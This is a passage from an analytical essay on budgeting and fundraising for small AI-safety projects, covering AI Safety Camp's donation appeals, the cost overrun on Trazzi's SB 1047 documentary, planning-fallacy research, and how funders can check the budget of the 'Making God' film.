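Low pay for organisers can also hide a shortfall. The $313,000 budget for the tenth edition allowed $42,000 for each organiser. The $40,000 version of the eleventh allowed Ellen and Kralisch $30,500 each, a combined $23,000 less. They may have worked fewer hours, taken lower pay or both. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's matching money later helped pay for a $10,000 salary raise.

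Unpaid staff have less time to choose and improve projects. During the ninth edition, the volunteers said they had to settle for a good-enough selection process. They rejected a third of proposals to stop or slow AI development and a fifth of the others. Ellen considers the third and fourth editions the weakest and links this to their very small budgets. Money was only part of the problem, because Ellen was burned out during the third and the pandemic forced the fourth online at short notice.

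Participants contribute far more unpaid time than the organisers do. If 150 people each worked 140 hours, their 21,000 hours would be worth $315,000 at $15 an hour, more than the camp sought in the largest version of its appeal for the eleventh edition. Participants also gain skills and contacts, so not all of this time is a subsidy to the camp. But when the camp cuts stipends, most of the work remains and participants bear more of its cost.

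### The twelfth edition

The camp opened its appeal for the twelfth edition in January 2026, with a $20,000 minimum and a one-to-one match from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Ellen estimated basic costs at up to $126,000, covering organisers' salaries and up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. Money above that would extend the camp's runway and, if the appeal reached its $90,000 goal, help hire another organiser. Neither part of the budget included stipends.

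The appeal reached its minimum because one donor gave $40,000. Four others gave $290 between them. If the fund matched every dollar, the camp would have received $80,580, which is twice the minimum but about $45,000 less than the $126,000 it estimated for basic costs.

An earlier drive for matched donations had raised $20,000 of a $110,000 goal, all from three donors. Two gave a total of $15,000 for projects to stop or pause AI, and the third gave $5,000 without restrictions. AI Safety Camp planned to use the matching money mainly for low-income stipends, team expenses and the salary raise in the eleventh edition. Donors who had not chosen to support stipends therefore helped restore some of them.

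### The camp's record and its critics

To argue for more funding, the organisers mainly cite what past participants did next. By December 2024 they had counted 43 jobs in AI safety, ten new organisations and $1.4 million in later grants to projects that began at the camp. Nine editions had involved roughly 410 participants by then, or about ten for every known job. The organisers warned that their list was incomplete.

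The grants were much more concentrated. One project on policy for high-risk AI received $594,000, about 43% of the total. Another $305,000 went to a project on whether advanced AI can be controlled at all, which appears to be the one Ellen leads. Together, they received nearly two-thirds of the money. The total shows that funders valued some of the camp's projects highly, but it is a poor guide to what an additional project would probably achieve.

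Salter also asked what participants would have been doing otherwise, but Linsefors replied only about stipends. Several former participants gave their own answers on Ellen's page. JJ Hepburn thought the camp had brought forward full-time AI-safety work by at least 18 months. Ariel Gil estimated at least a year, and Lucius Bushnaq thought a career in the field might never have happened without the camp.

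These accounts suggest the camp often helps people enter the field sooner. But they come from supporters who chose to comment on an appeal, so the average effect is probably smaller. Some participants could have joined another programme, and some would have started a project by themselves. Williams had led a team at the camp, and two of the team's members then made AI safety their main focus. Williams doubted that a more selective programme would have offered the same chance.

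Linsefors answered a related worry by pointing out that more people want to work on AI safety than there are places for them. Even a mediocre project may teach them more than studying alone. That argument is strongest for people whom other programmes reject. The camp would have better evidence if it tracked the applicants it rejected. If similar people who narrowly missed a place found jobs almost as quickly as participants, the camp's contribution would be smaller than the job count suggests.

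Some funders doubted the projects. According to the organisers, an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund had little interest in most of the ninth edition's projects. Leong had benefited from the programme but wanted it to select projects more strictly. Linsefors replied that every project already needed a convincing explanation of how it could help. Austin Chen gave $1,000 but hesitated to give more, partly because Ellen supported stopping AI development and partly because other donors seemed reluctant.

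Bushnaq argued that the usual funders had repeatedly been wrong about the camp, and gave another $5,000 after the eleventh edition's appeal had passed $40,000. The fund's 2025 award somewhat supports that view, since the fund had not given the camp a main grant the year before. Evaluators are also likely to disagree about a programme that accepts projects with very different aims.

### Repeated warnings that the camp might close

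The January 2024 warning stated how much money was missing, when the pledges would lapse and why the organisers could not work unpaid again. Many supporters had not known that the camp was short of money. A year later, Ellen reused the first warning's title in a new one and said the team did not want to post it again.

Manifund's records for the three appeals show a fall in support from smaller donors.

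| Edition | Number of gifts | Total raised | From gifts of $10,000 or more | From smaller gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth | 35 | $68,463 | $30,000 | $38,463 |
| Eleventh | 25 | $45,185 | $32,020 | $13,165 |
| Twelfth | 5 | $40,290 | $40,000 | $290 |

The twelfth edition is weak evidence that donors had grown tired of emergency appeals. Its appeal did not threaten closure, and the $40,000 gift arrived before the small ones, so other donors had less reason to think their money was necessary. The tenth and eleventh editions are a fairer comparison because both appeals included a warning, and smaller gifts still fell by about two-thirds between them. Donor fatigue could explain that fall, but so could Linsefors's departure, the public criticism or a general shortage of money.

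The 2025 warning also needed more explanation than the first, because the eleventh edition would not begin until January 2026 and a February 2025 deadline may have seemed artificial. But Ellen and Kralisch needed to decide whether to look for other jobs that year. If the appeal had failed and both had left, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's award might have come too late to save the camp.

Donors could not judge that risk without knowing what other money the camp might receive. The award was worth up to $200,000, more than four times what the appeal raised. Any future warning should list the camp's savings, its pending applications and the dates when funders will decide. Donors could then tell whether their money would pay for a whole edition or keep two people employed for a few months while a larger funder decided.

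## Drawing up a budget that will hold

AI Safety Camp's organisers could tell donors what each sum would buy because they had run the programme many times. A team doing something for the first time has to estimate, and its first estimate is usually too low. Michaël Trazzi, who makes videos and podcasts about AI safety, has published a frank account of one such estimate, for a documentary about SB 1047, the vetoed California AI bill.

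On 28 October 2024, after filming 23 interviews, Trazzi asked the public for $35,000 to finish a one-hour film in ten weeks (*Finishing The SB-1047 Documentary*, 2024). With $55,000, Trazzi expected to record more interviews and finish in six weeks, while people still remembered SB-1047. Another $30,000 would cover time and money already spent.

The film came out on 5 May 2025. Manifund's *SB-1047 Documentary Post-mortem*, which Trazzi wrote, gives the final cost and explains the delays. The finished film was also much shorter than planned. In *Things I Learned Making The SB-1047 Documentary*, Trazzi (2025) describes leaving out some interviews to focus on the story of the bill.

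| | Slower plan | Faster plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $35,000 | $55,000 | $157,000 |
| Time from the appeal | 10 weeks | 6 weeks | 27 weeks |
| Length of film | 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes |

The film took 4.5 times as long as the faster plan allowed and cost about 2.9 times as much. It took 2.7 times as long as the slower plan allowed and cost 4.5 times as much. An automatic summary under one copy of the post-mortem gives "more than 4x" for both time and money, which doesn't match either plan.

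The cost overrun may be smaller than it looks. Trazzi doesn't say whether the $157,000 includes spending before the appeal. If it does, it should be compared with the full $85,000 request, and the film cost about 1.8 times the plan.

The $157,000 also does not include pay for most of the director's work. Trazzi had planned to take $15,000 for ten weeks, or $1,500 a week, and did not increase it when the work took 27 weeks. At the same weekly rate, the director's pay would have been $40,500 and the film would have cost about $182,500.

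Donors gave about $143,000. The appeal raised $119,000, the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit that works on risks from AI) gave $20,000, and $4,000 came from a grant that Ryan Kidd had made to another of Trazzi's projects. The remaining gap of $14,000 was almost as large as the director's pay. If Trazzi covered it personally, the director was left with almost no pay for the film.

### Where the time went

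The table divides the 27 weeks into four periods, with approximate dates.

| Period | Weeks | Main work | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October to 23 November | 4 | Rough cut for a conference | Rushed work that was hard to reuse |
| 24 November to 31 January | 10 | Hiring, and editing by one person | Shortage of money, holidays, wildfires |
| February and March | 8 | Editing, then graphics, music and sound | Steps that had to follow one another |
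| 1 April to 5 May | 5 | Preparing the release | Waiting for distributors |

In November Trazzi hurried to finish a 65-minute rough cut for The Curve, an AI conference. The team later had to repeat much of the work because the editor did not stay and it changed its software. Trazzi defended the screening in a later comment on Manifund, saying that it gave the team a deadline and led to introductions to people who donated significant sums, and that having a rough cut helped him hire more experienced professionals. The team could have avoided repeating the work by making the rough cut with the people and software it would use for the final film.

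Trazzi spent much of December looking for a full-time editor, and then the holidays interrupted the work. Trazzi could not yet afford an assistant, archive researcher or graphics artist, so the new editor did all these jobs alone, which was slow. In January the Los Angeles wildfires directly affected the editor. When more money arrived, Trazzi had to find the rest of the team, and the project's files needed reorganising before several people could work on them.

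Seven people worked full-time in February and March, but most of the music, graphics and sound had to wait for picture lock, the point at which the editor stops changing the shots. If the editor shortens a scene after that, the composer and sound mixer may have to redo their work.

The film was ready in April, but Trazzi waited most of the month for answers from the *New York Times*, *Wired* and other outlets. Some showed strong interest, but the film did not fit their publication policies. Trazzi then released it on YouTube, as the appeal had proposed.

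### Low estimates, added scope and late money

The clearest budgeting mistake was leaving out people the film needed. On 26 November Trazzi told donors on Manifund that the estimate had not allowed for animation, a composer, or the two months or more an experienced editor would need to turn a rough cut into a finished film. The six-week plan would have been unrealistic even if all the money had arrived on the first day, because the larger team needed eight weeks even with a rough cut to work from.

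Some of the extra spending paid for a more ambitious production. Trazzi says the film was delayed because the appeal raised more than the original request, which meant hiring many more professionals. The film ended up with four editors and its own music, some of it played on real instruments. The faster plan allowed about $920 for each minute of the finished film, while the actual cost was about $5,200. A shorter film isn't necessarily cheaper, because cutting an hour to 30 minutes takes work. But Trazzi could have tidied up the rough cut and released it for much less.

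Nobody can divide the $102,000 overrun exactly between poor estimates and added scope, because Trazzi published only the order of the largest costs: editing, then motion graphics, then music and sound. All three include work that any finished film would need and work that Trazzi could have simplified.

The timing of the donations also caused some of the delay. An early Manifund call for donations listed $16,000 raised towards the $55,000. The total reached about $55,300 by late November, when the faster plan had only a week or two left. Another $63,700 came later, including a single gift of $41,162. Trazzi could not responsibly have hired seven people in November in the hope of receiving that gift.

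Late funding explains only part of the overrun. Trazzi estimates that having the whole team from the start would have saved two months and working in person another month. Subtracting those three months and the five weeks before release leaves about nine weeks, 50% longer than the faster plan. The remainder would be longer if the savings overlap.

### Why plans are too optimistic

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) describe the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take even after seeing similar projects run late. Planners usually think through the steps of their own project and ask what might go wrong with each, which Kahneman and Tversky call an internal approach. An external approach starts with how long similar projects took.

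The internal approach fails partly because a planner who looks at each step separately can miss that many small risks add up to a large one. Suppose a film has six steps that must follow one another, and each has an 80% chance of finishing on time. If the risks are independent and no step can make up lost time, the film has a 26% chance of finishing on time.

Adding some extra time is rarely enough, according to Kahneman and Tversky, because the adjusted figure stays too close to the original. Trazzi's second forecast, for example, made on 26 November after a month of editing, was that the film would be released in late January at best, or in early February. That allowed about ten more weeks, but the film came out after 23.

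*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) measured the same error among 37 psychology students close to finishing a thesis. On average they expected to need 33.9 more days and took 55.5, and fewer than a third finished by the date they predicted. The average leaves out four students who had still not finished two semesters later, so the true delay was longer.

Buehler and colleagues also asked the students when they would finish their theses if everything went as badly as it could. Fewer than half finished even by that date. A founder who budgets for the worst case they can imagine may therefore still run out of money. The students' estimates were still useful for comparing theses, because students who predicted they would take longer generally did.

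*Backward planning* cites studies that found the planning fallacy in personal, academic and work-related tasks. More professional management does not seem to remove it. The Project Management Institute's *Planning for the planning fallacy* reports that many public and private projects still promise too much, despite wider use of project-management tools.

People also tend to blame their delays on causes that seem unlikely to recur. In another experiment by Buehler and colleagues, students who finished late gave more temporary and specific reasons than students who finished on time. The wildfires and the conference were both unusual, and Trazzi's next film will probably avoid them. But other unusual events could affect it, so its budget still needs an allowance for unforeseen problems.

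A low budget may be deliberate. Buehler and colleagues note that promoters of large construction projects may understate costs to win approval, and founders making a public appeal face a similar temptation if they fear that a higher figure will put donors off. Trazzi described the original estimates as too optimistic and did not suggest that they were deliberately low. Better forecasting can help a founder who has made a mistake, but not one who knows the real cost and asks for less.

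### Forecasting from finished projects

Reference-class forecasting is a way of putting the external approach into practice. The planner chooses a group of similar finished projects, finds out how long they took or what they cost, and uses those results to correct the estimate for the new project. Kahneman and Tversky set out five steps:

1. Choose the group, known as the reference class.
2. Find its average result and how widely the results vary.
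3. Make an ordinary estimate for the new project.
4. Judge how well such estimates have predicted results in the past.
5. Move the estimate towards the average, and move it further if past estimates were poor guides.

Suppose similar films took 26 weeks on average and a director expects the new one to take 10. The forecast should be 26 weeks if past estimates had no predictive value and 10 if they were perfect. With a predictive value of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the forecast is 26 + 0.4 × (10 − 26), or about 20 weeks.

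Kahneman and Tversky had not systematically tested the procedure when they proposed it. Buehler and colleagues later tested a related idea with 123 students, who had one or two weeks to complete a one-hour computer assignment. One group just predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished similar work. A third group also described how the new assignment might follow the same pattern.

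| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted time | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 days |
| Recalled past work | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 days |
| Connected it to the new task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 days |

Remembering past delays did not make predictions much more realistic unless the students also connected those delays to the new task. Making that connection removed the optimism, but the predictions were off by about as much as before, because some students now overestimated the time they would need. This is still an improvement for a small organisation, because finishing early does much less damage than running out of money. But a single project can overrun even an unbiased forecast by a wide margin, so the team needs a reserve.

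Another common remedy, recommended in the LessWrong essay *Planning Fallacy*, is to ask an experienced outsider how long similar projects have taken and accept the answer, however long it sounds. This is good advice for a founder with no comparable experience, but outsiders make mistakes too. In a study by Buehler and colleagues, people who predicted when someone else would finish a task overestimated the time.

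Trazzi could have checked the schedule against how long documentaries usually take. In *A Fresh 2025 Introduction to Documentary Budgeting and Scheduling*, Bahar (2025) cites a rule from an association of documentary editors: allow about a month of editing for every ten minutes of finished film. Bahar's sample schedule then adds 12 weeks for work such as colour, sound and music, and four weeks to prepare the final files. By these figures, a one-hour film would need about 42 weeks and a 30-minute film about 29. The sample schedule is for a $1.3 million production, so 29 weeks is probably too high for a short film, and it is partly luck that it comes close to the actual 27. Even so, a quick check would have shown that six weeks was extraordinarily fast for an hour-long film.

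Finding comparable costs is harder. According to Bahar, the average budget at a leading documentary pitching event in 2023 was between $416,000 and $640,000. In a survey of 74 British documentary makers that Trazzi cites on Manifund, only 13% had budgets over £400,000. The pitching event attracts ambitious projects, and its figures are what film-makers hoped to raise. A team should look for finished projects of a similar size and ask what they cost.

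### A budgeting procedure for small teams

The first step is to decide what counts as finished. Bahar calls this the "finish line", and it can be a YouTube upload, a festival premiere or a sale to a broadcaster. The next step is to list every stage needed to get there, including fundraising and hiring, and mark the ones that can't begin until another ends. Fundraising and hiring took up much of Trazzi's winter. A training programme also has stages that depend on earlier ones, since it can't match participants with mentors until it has chosen both.

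The next step is to price every stage by multiplying the amount of work by a rate. "Editor, 13 weeks at $3,000" is easier to check than "editing, $39,000". Bahar recommends spending hours on calls with possible crew and suppliers before settling the figures. The quickest way to find missing roles is to ask someone who has finished a similar project to list everyone they paid. Trazzi eventually spoke to more than 50 professionals and hired 16 of them. A few of those conversations before the appeal would probably have revealed the need for a composer and an animator.

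The budget should list the founder's pay at a weekly rate. If the fee is fixed, each week of delay lowers the founder's weekly pay without changing the total in the budget. Bahar says that a director's fee is often 5% to 10% of a documentary's budget, and a higher share of a small one. Trazzi's fee was about 9%, which is within the usual range, but it came to a low weekly rate over 27 weeks. Founders who accept less can show the full rate and record the difference as their own contribution.

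The third step is to compare the total with the costs of finished projects. An organisation can ask three to five teams for their first budget and final cost, then divide the final cost by the first budget. If the typical team spent 1.5 times its first budget, a new estimate of $60,000 should become about $90,000. Kahneman and Tversky point out that projects that look too different to compare by cost may be comparable by percentage overrun. For example, the founders of a conference and of a film may forget the same sorts of expense.

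The budget also needs a contingency for surprises, such as an editor leaving halfway through. Bahar puts it at 6% to 10% for documentaries. That is too little to cover roles left out of the budget. For Trazzi, 10% of $55,000 would have been $5,500, and the overrun was $102,000. A team needs a larger reserve if it has never done this kind of work or has found no comparable projects. It may need less if it has already raised its estimate to match other projects' final costs, since those include typical surprises.

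Keeping the contingency separate is safer than adding a little time to every stage, because people often use the time they have. In the computer-assignment experiment, students with a one-week deadline took 4.3 days on average to do the same hour of work that took students with a two-week deadline 9.1 days.

The last step is to match each funding level with a version of the project that the team can complete. Bahar gives three budgets for the same film, of $676,700, $484,700 and $311,700, and the cheapest requires favours and painful compromises. Bahar advises film-makers to show funders only the largest budget. That may help in negotiations with a broadcaster, but a public appeal should describe the cheaper versions too.

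### Reworking the film's budget

The budget below is drawn up as if Trazzi had finished filming and were about to launch the appeal. The director's rate is Trazzi's own $1,500 a week. The $3,000 rate for editors and graphics artists is an assumption taken from what Trazzi said a leading motion-graphics artist had asked for. Editing times for the two films follow the editors' rule of a month for every ten minutes. All other amounts are assumptions that Trazzi would have needed to replace with quotes.

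| | Six edited interviews | 20-minute film | 30-minute film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 7 weeks | 14 weeks | 26 weeks |
| Director | $10,500 | $21,000 | $39,000 |
| Editor | $18,000 (6 weeks) | $27,000 (9 weeks) | $39,000 (13 weeks) |
| Assistant editor | – | – | $15,000 (10 weeks) |
| Motion graphics | – | $3,000 (1 week) | $18,000 (6 weeks) |
| Music, sound and colour | $1,000 | $5,000 | $18,000 |
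| Archive footage, captions, legal advice, publicity | $500 | $5,000 | $16,000 |
| Contingency of 10% | $3,000 | $6,100 | $14,500 |
| Platform fee of 5% | $1,700 | $3,500 | $8,400 |
| **Amount to raise** | **about $35,000** | **about $71,000** | **about $168,000** |

On these assumptions, the $35,000 that Trazzi hoped would finish an hour-long film pays for six edited interviews. The $55,000 plan would not cover even a simple 20-minute film, which would need about $60,000 even with a cheaper editor at $2,000 a week. The estimate for the 30-minute film is close to what Trazzi's film cost, but this doesn't prove the method works, because it is easy in hindsight to remember to budget for an animator.

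Trazzi could have set the appeal's minimum at $35,000, promised the interviews, and listed the two films as options if more money arrived. By late November the appeal had raised enough for the interviews but was about $16,000 short of the cost of the 20-minute film. The eventual $143,000 would have covered the 20-minute film twice over but fallen $25,000 short of the cost of the 30-minute one. Trazzi would then have had to find that $25,000 before hiring a full team, or use the spare money to improve the shorter film.

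This more cautious plan has a serious drawback. Without the rough cut, Trazzi might not have met the donors who made the larger budget possible, and a goal of $168,000 might have discouraged his first donors. Most independent documentary makers raise money in stages for this reason. Bahar and a co-director spent seven years financing *The Silence of Others*, and larger partners began to join only when the two had a good 15-minute sample, nearly halfway through that period.

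A team can plan for this by budgeting for the sample as a separate project. Four weeks of a director and an editor would cost $18,000 at the rates above, before fees and contingency. The appeal should tell donors that this money pays for a sample and explain what the team will release if nobody funds the rest. For Trazzi, the first few edited interviews could have shown larger donors what the film might look like, and the public could have watched them even if the film never appeared.

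The team should also repeat the forecast after the first stage, using the time it actually took. If four planned weeks of editing took six, the simplest assumption is that the remaining work will also take 50% longer than planned. A 13-week edit would then take about 20 weeks, and the extra seven weeks would cost $31,500 for the director and editor alone, more than twice the contingency for the 30-minute film. At that point the team can still afford to switch to the 20-minute version.

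## Judging a proposal that asks for too little

A funder has to spot an underestimated budget before the work starts, usually from the proposal alone, and then decide what to do about it. A founder who underestimates a budget, as Trazzi did with the SB 1047 film, discovers the mistake while doing the work. "Making God", another documentary about AI, is a good practice case for funders because its makers published their first budget, several later estimates and long answers to a critic.

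### The budget for "Making God"

Connor Axiotes, who had advised a British cabinet minister on communications, and the director Mike Narouei set out to make a feature-length film about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people). They wanted to reach viewers who knew little about AI by showing the film at a major festival and then selling it to a streaming service such as Netflix. In April 2025, Axiotes (2025) asked for £226,500 ($293,046) to cover three months of work.

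| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Crew, 30 days | £87,000 |
| Equipment, mostly hired for 18 shooting days | £41,000 |
| Accommodation | £30,000 |
| Director and executive producer | £30,000 |
| Unforeseen costs, legal advice and insurance | £25,000 |
| Travel | £13,500 |
| **Total** | **£226,500** |

The items add up, and some are detailed enough to check, such as £650 a day for the director of photography. But there is nothing for editing, music, graphics, sound or archive footage, so the full sum would have left the team with a lot of interviews and no one to turn them into a film.

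Donations to this appeal reached at least $198,624 (Axiotes, 2025, *Making God*), while the makers' estimates of the total cost rose quickly. The table adds up the figures they gave at each point, most of them in comments on Manifund's *Geoffrey Hinton & Yoshua Bengio Interviews Secured, Funding Still Needed* and in a second appeal, Manifund's *Making God's post production aiming for Netflix*.

| Date | Makers' figures | Implied total |
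|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $293,046 for three months | $293,046 |
| Mid-2025 | $140,000 raised, $500,000 to finish, $100,000 for marketing | $740,000 |
| Second appeal, later in 2025 | $300,000 raised, $327,500 for post-production, $102,000 for festivals | $730,000 |
| Reply to a critic soon afterwards | $350,000 received, $400,000 promised, $650,000 still to raise | $1.4 million |
| March 2026 | About $1.6 million raised or secured | Not given |

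Axiotes announced in July 2026 that the film was fully financed. In November, Axiotes expected to finish it early in 2027 and declined to estimate the chance of a sale to a major streaming service, because documentary sales are so uncertain.

### A bad budget or a cheap first stage

The April budget can be read as a serious underestimate. The appeal described a finished film and then listed the money needed "to create a product like this", so a donor could reasonably have concluded that $293,046 would pay for the whole film. The $1.4 million figure is 4.8 times that amount, and even the $730,000 that the makers later called the minimum for a festival-only version is 2.5 times as much.

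Alternatively, the money may have been for a first stage. In the same appeal, the makers called the first five interviews a "Proof of Concept" to show funders, and asked for money to hire a full filming crew. Most independent documentary makers, including Bahar, raise money in stages like this. After the early work, the makers partnered with Insight Films, whose recent documentaries include two released on Netflix, and three of its senior producers joined the project. The makers also began planning for a cinema release, so part of the increase in cost came from a more ambitious film.

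The second reading fits what happened better, but donors in April 2025 could not have relied on it. The later fundraising also does not show that the first budget was sound. Investors may have joined because of the interviews, the subject or Insight's reputation, and nobody can yet judge whether the finished film justifies its cost.

The makers could have prevented the confusion with one extra page. Bahar's sample budget has a column for each phase, from research to festivals, so a funder can see which phases a grant would pay for and which would still need funding. Even a rough total beside the words "filming only" would have been enough for "Making God".

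### Checking the figures

A funder can do most of the useful checks in an hour. The first is to add up the lines. In mid-2025 Axiotes estimated post-production, the work that follows filming, at about $351,000. The items listed in the same comment come to $251,000:

- $60,000 for the director and executive producer
- $40,000 for motion graphics
- $30,000 for rights
- $30,000 for miscellaneous costs and contingency
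- $18,000 for composers
- $18,000 for the final files
- $15,000 for an editor
- $12,000 for archive work
- $10,000 for an assistant editor
- $10,000 for colour
- $8,000 for sound

The missing $100,000 may be a typing error or an item left off the list. It also equals the marketing estimate, which the comment said was separate.

The editor's fee was far too low, so correcting the sum alone would not have improved the forecast. Editors' rule of thumb is a month of work for every ten minutes of film, so a 90-minute film needs nine months of editing, which costs about $117,000 at the $3,000 a week assumed for the SB 1047 film. Replacing the $15,000 fee with this figure brings the list to $353,000, almost exactly the stated total. This is probably a coincidence, but a funder who had noticed only the addition error would have lowered an estimate that was about right.

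Looking for missing stages would have been the most useful check in April. In Bahar's sample budget of $676,700, development and filming cost $298,400, or 44%. If "Making God" had the same proportions, a filming budget of $293,046 would imply a total of about $665,000. A few months later, the makers estimated $640,000 before marketing. The check would still have missed more than half of the eventual $1.4 million, because it can't account for a team's later decision to make a bigger film.

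A proposal may leave out a stage deliberately. Bahar notes that some broadcasters and film funders do not allow festival or publicity costs in a production budget, and some funders forbid a separate contingency, so film-makers spread it across other lines. The funder should ask where the missing cost appears and who will pay it.

Comparing unit prices can show which part of a budget is weak. The New York shoot for an interview with the AI researcher Gary Marcus took two days and cost just over $17,000, including travel and a full crew. Eighteen days at that rate would cost about $153,000. The April budget included roughly $222,000 for crew, equipment, travel and accommodation, so the filming was not underpriced. The later estimate of $150,000 for another eight to ten interviews is also reasonable, since they would cost $136,000 to $170,000 at $17,000 each.

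Quantities should match too. The budget paid the crew for 30 days but hired equipment for 18. If the crew needed that equipment every day, the team was £24,000 short. The other 12 days may have been for travel and preparation, which a funder could easily ask about. Bahar also advises against vague allowances because nobody can test them. For example, the £25,000 for insurance, lawyers and anything unforeseen doesn't show how much would be left for surprises after the predictable bills.

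The funder should then compare income with spending. Axiotes reported raising $139,923 by mid-2025 and spending roughly $38,000 before filming and $102,700 since. Those costs total about $140,700, so the team had apparently spent everything it raised. This matters more to a potential donor than the description of the film as one-third complete. If the film needed another $500,000, the team had spent 22% of the total cost.

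Finally, a funder can ask what would exist if no more money came. In mid-2025 the team had seven expert interviews, ten interviews with members of the public and more than five hours of behind-the-scenes footage. It could have edited and released some of the interviews, but it had planned to use the first five mainly to persuade funders. The April appeal listed three ways the project might fail: festivals might reject the film, streaming services might not want it, and people might refuse interviews. It did not mention running out of money before the edit. A plan for that outcome would have let donors judge how much of their gift might be wasted.

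Much of this information became public because Anton Makiievskyi asked on the appeal's page how much the team had raised and how much more it needed. Austin Chen had earlier praised Axiotes there for being open about costs. Publishing the figures exposed the makers to criticism that a vaguer team would have avoided, and funders should be careful not to punish them for being open.

### Trazzi's critique

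Michaël Trazzi wrote the most detailed public review, a comment on the second appeal arguing that its budget was too high. Narouei had worked on Trazzi's SB 1047 film, mostly on editing and motion graphics, with about ten days of art direction. Trazzi knew Narouei's work and had recently paid for similar services. But Trazzi was also assessing a former colleague whose film needed money from some of the same donors. The comment mentioned the connection, praised the project and expressed hope that it would succeed.

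Trazzi's main objections concerned the $327,500 for post-production:

- The budget had $130,000 for a studio, which would charge a premium for speed and for management that the film's director and producer could do themselves.
- Stock and archive footage would take $90,000, or 27% of the total. The $40,000 for stock clips alone would buy between 80 and 500 of them.
- The $30,000 for motion graphics would pay a leading artist for ten weeks, though the schedule left about four.
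- A $40,000 buffer seemed too large when studios should agree a fixed price.

The objection to the stock footage is the most convincing. The makers wanted clips of places such as data centres and political institutions, which Trazzi considered among the easiest to film or find. They replied that they would buy clips only where filming was impractical, and that their figures were "ceilings, not targets". That does not explain why the ceiling was $40,000, whereas a list of the scenes they could not film would have.

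Trazzi's criticism of the buffer is weaker. The buffer was 12% of the budget, only slightly above Bahar's usual range. A studio's fixed price covers the work in the contract, so the team would still have to pay if it changed the film or lost an editor.

The makers also rejected Trazzi's comparison with British documentaries in general, only 8% of which had budgets above £800,000 in a 2023 survey. They said films meant for international distribution commonly cost a little over $1 million. Bahar's figures partly support them. At a leading pitching event in 2023, projects with American, Canadian or British participation had an average budget of around $900,000, and films backed by streaming services can cost $3 million or more. The planned $1.4 million was high but plausible for the film they wanted to sell, though donors still had to decide whether to pay for it or for a cheaper one.

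The project's April budget was too low because it left out post-production, and the revised budget a few months later was too high because it included post-production at studio rates. A team that has underestimated its costs may well overestimate them the next time, so funders should check a revised budget as carefully as the original.

Trazzi's questions about the makers' record were also useful. The second appeal credited Narouei with directing "long-form documentaries", and Trazzi asked which ones. The makers replied that an AI model they had used to edit the text had added the false claim, and that Narouei had directed no other documentary. A first-time director can make a good film but is likely to exceed the budget by more, so the correction matters for assessing the budget as well as the team's credibility.

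Trazzi also asked who would profit if the film sold. The makers hoped to sell it for more than it cost and planned to share the revenue with investors. Large donors could become investors on the same terms, with a minimum of $10,000. Small donors would get a credit and reports on the film's impact. A prospective donor to a project like this should ask why investors won't cover the cost. In the early months, the film was probably too risky for them. That explanation became less persuasive once investors had promised $400,000.

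### What the funder can do

Declining is sensible when the corrected cost makes the project poor value, or when the funder cannot tell what it would cost. The funder can still reconsider later. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* argues that donors who know little now, but will know more later, usually gain more by waiting than by giving sooner. A donor who had waited three months to support "Making God" would have had a much better idea of its total cost. But a team with no savings may not last three months, and early donations sometimes produce the information that other donors are waiting for.

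The funder can instead ask for a new budget. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, describes this as an ordinary part of the job. Grantmakers may ask an applicant to expand one part of a project and shrink another, change the length of a grant, or hire for a role the applicant had not considered. Hazell's advice covers proposals in general and sets no rule for budgets that leave out a stage, but it shows that an applicant to Coefficient may get a chance to correct such a budget if a grantmaker has time.

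Working out a new budget takes the funder an hour or two, which is hard to justify for a $5,000 grant but easy for $50,000. The applicant may also agree to whatever the funder suggests because, as *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* points out, people running projects try to keep their funders happy. It is safer to ask "who will edit the film, and what have they quoted?" than to propose a figure.

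Funders may not know enough to ask the right questions. In *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program*, Scott Alexander, who runs ACX Grants, compares starting a grants programme to being a medical student who sees their first real patient and suddenly feels, after years of successful study, that they know nothing about medicine. Such a funder could pay someone who has finished a similar project to spend two hours reviewing the proposal. At $100 an hour, the review would cost 1% of a $20,000 grant.

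Sometimes the right response is to give more than the applicant asked for. *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025), by the grantmaker Jake Mendel, describes a request from Jason Gross for $10,000 to pay for computing in an experiment. Mendel encouraged bigger plans, and their conversations led to a $1 million grant to Gross and Rajashree Agrawal. The two founded Theorem, a company that works on proving software correct, and say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without his encouragement.

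Mendel told this story to recruit grantmakers, so it is presumably one of the best. The original $10,000 may have been plenty for the experiment, and Mendel paid for a different and much larger project. A funder who only corrects an underestimate gets the same project at a higher price, and should judge it again at that price. Suppose a funder requires $2 of value for each dollar and thinks a film is worth $600,000. The film passes at $293,046, but at $740,000 it returns 81 cents per dollar, so topping up the budget would be a mistake.

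Funding a self-contained stage avoids much of the uncertainty. A donor to "Making God" could have offered about $18,000 for the kind of sample suggested earlier for the SB 1047 film, provided the team also released two or three full interviews. This works less well for projects that cannot be divided, such as conferences.

Paying in instalments limits the loss when the stages are harder to separate. Hazell mentions making the second half of a grant conditional on milestones. If the milestone for a film is recording five more interviews, the team can meet it and still have no way to finish. A written quote from an editor, or another funder's commitment to pay for the edit, would be a better milestone. Instalments also make it harder for the team to offer long contracts, so the first payment should cover at least one complete piece of work.

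The last option is to pay only if others do. The threshold should be the corrected cost of something the team can finish. A pledge to "Making God" that took effect once the team had $150,000 for filming would have protected the donor from funding a half-filmed documentary, but the film could still have gone unedited for lack of money. Funders can also divide the cost between them. *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds* mentions an applicant whom the EA Infrastructure Fund and Open Philanthropy both approved, for different amounts or scopes, before agreeing who would pay what. In such a conversation, the funders would also learn whether each had assumed that the other was covering the missing stage.

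### When $20,000 depends on other people's money

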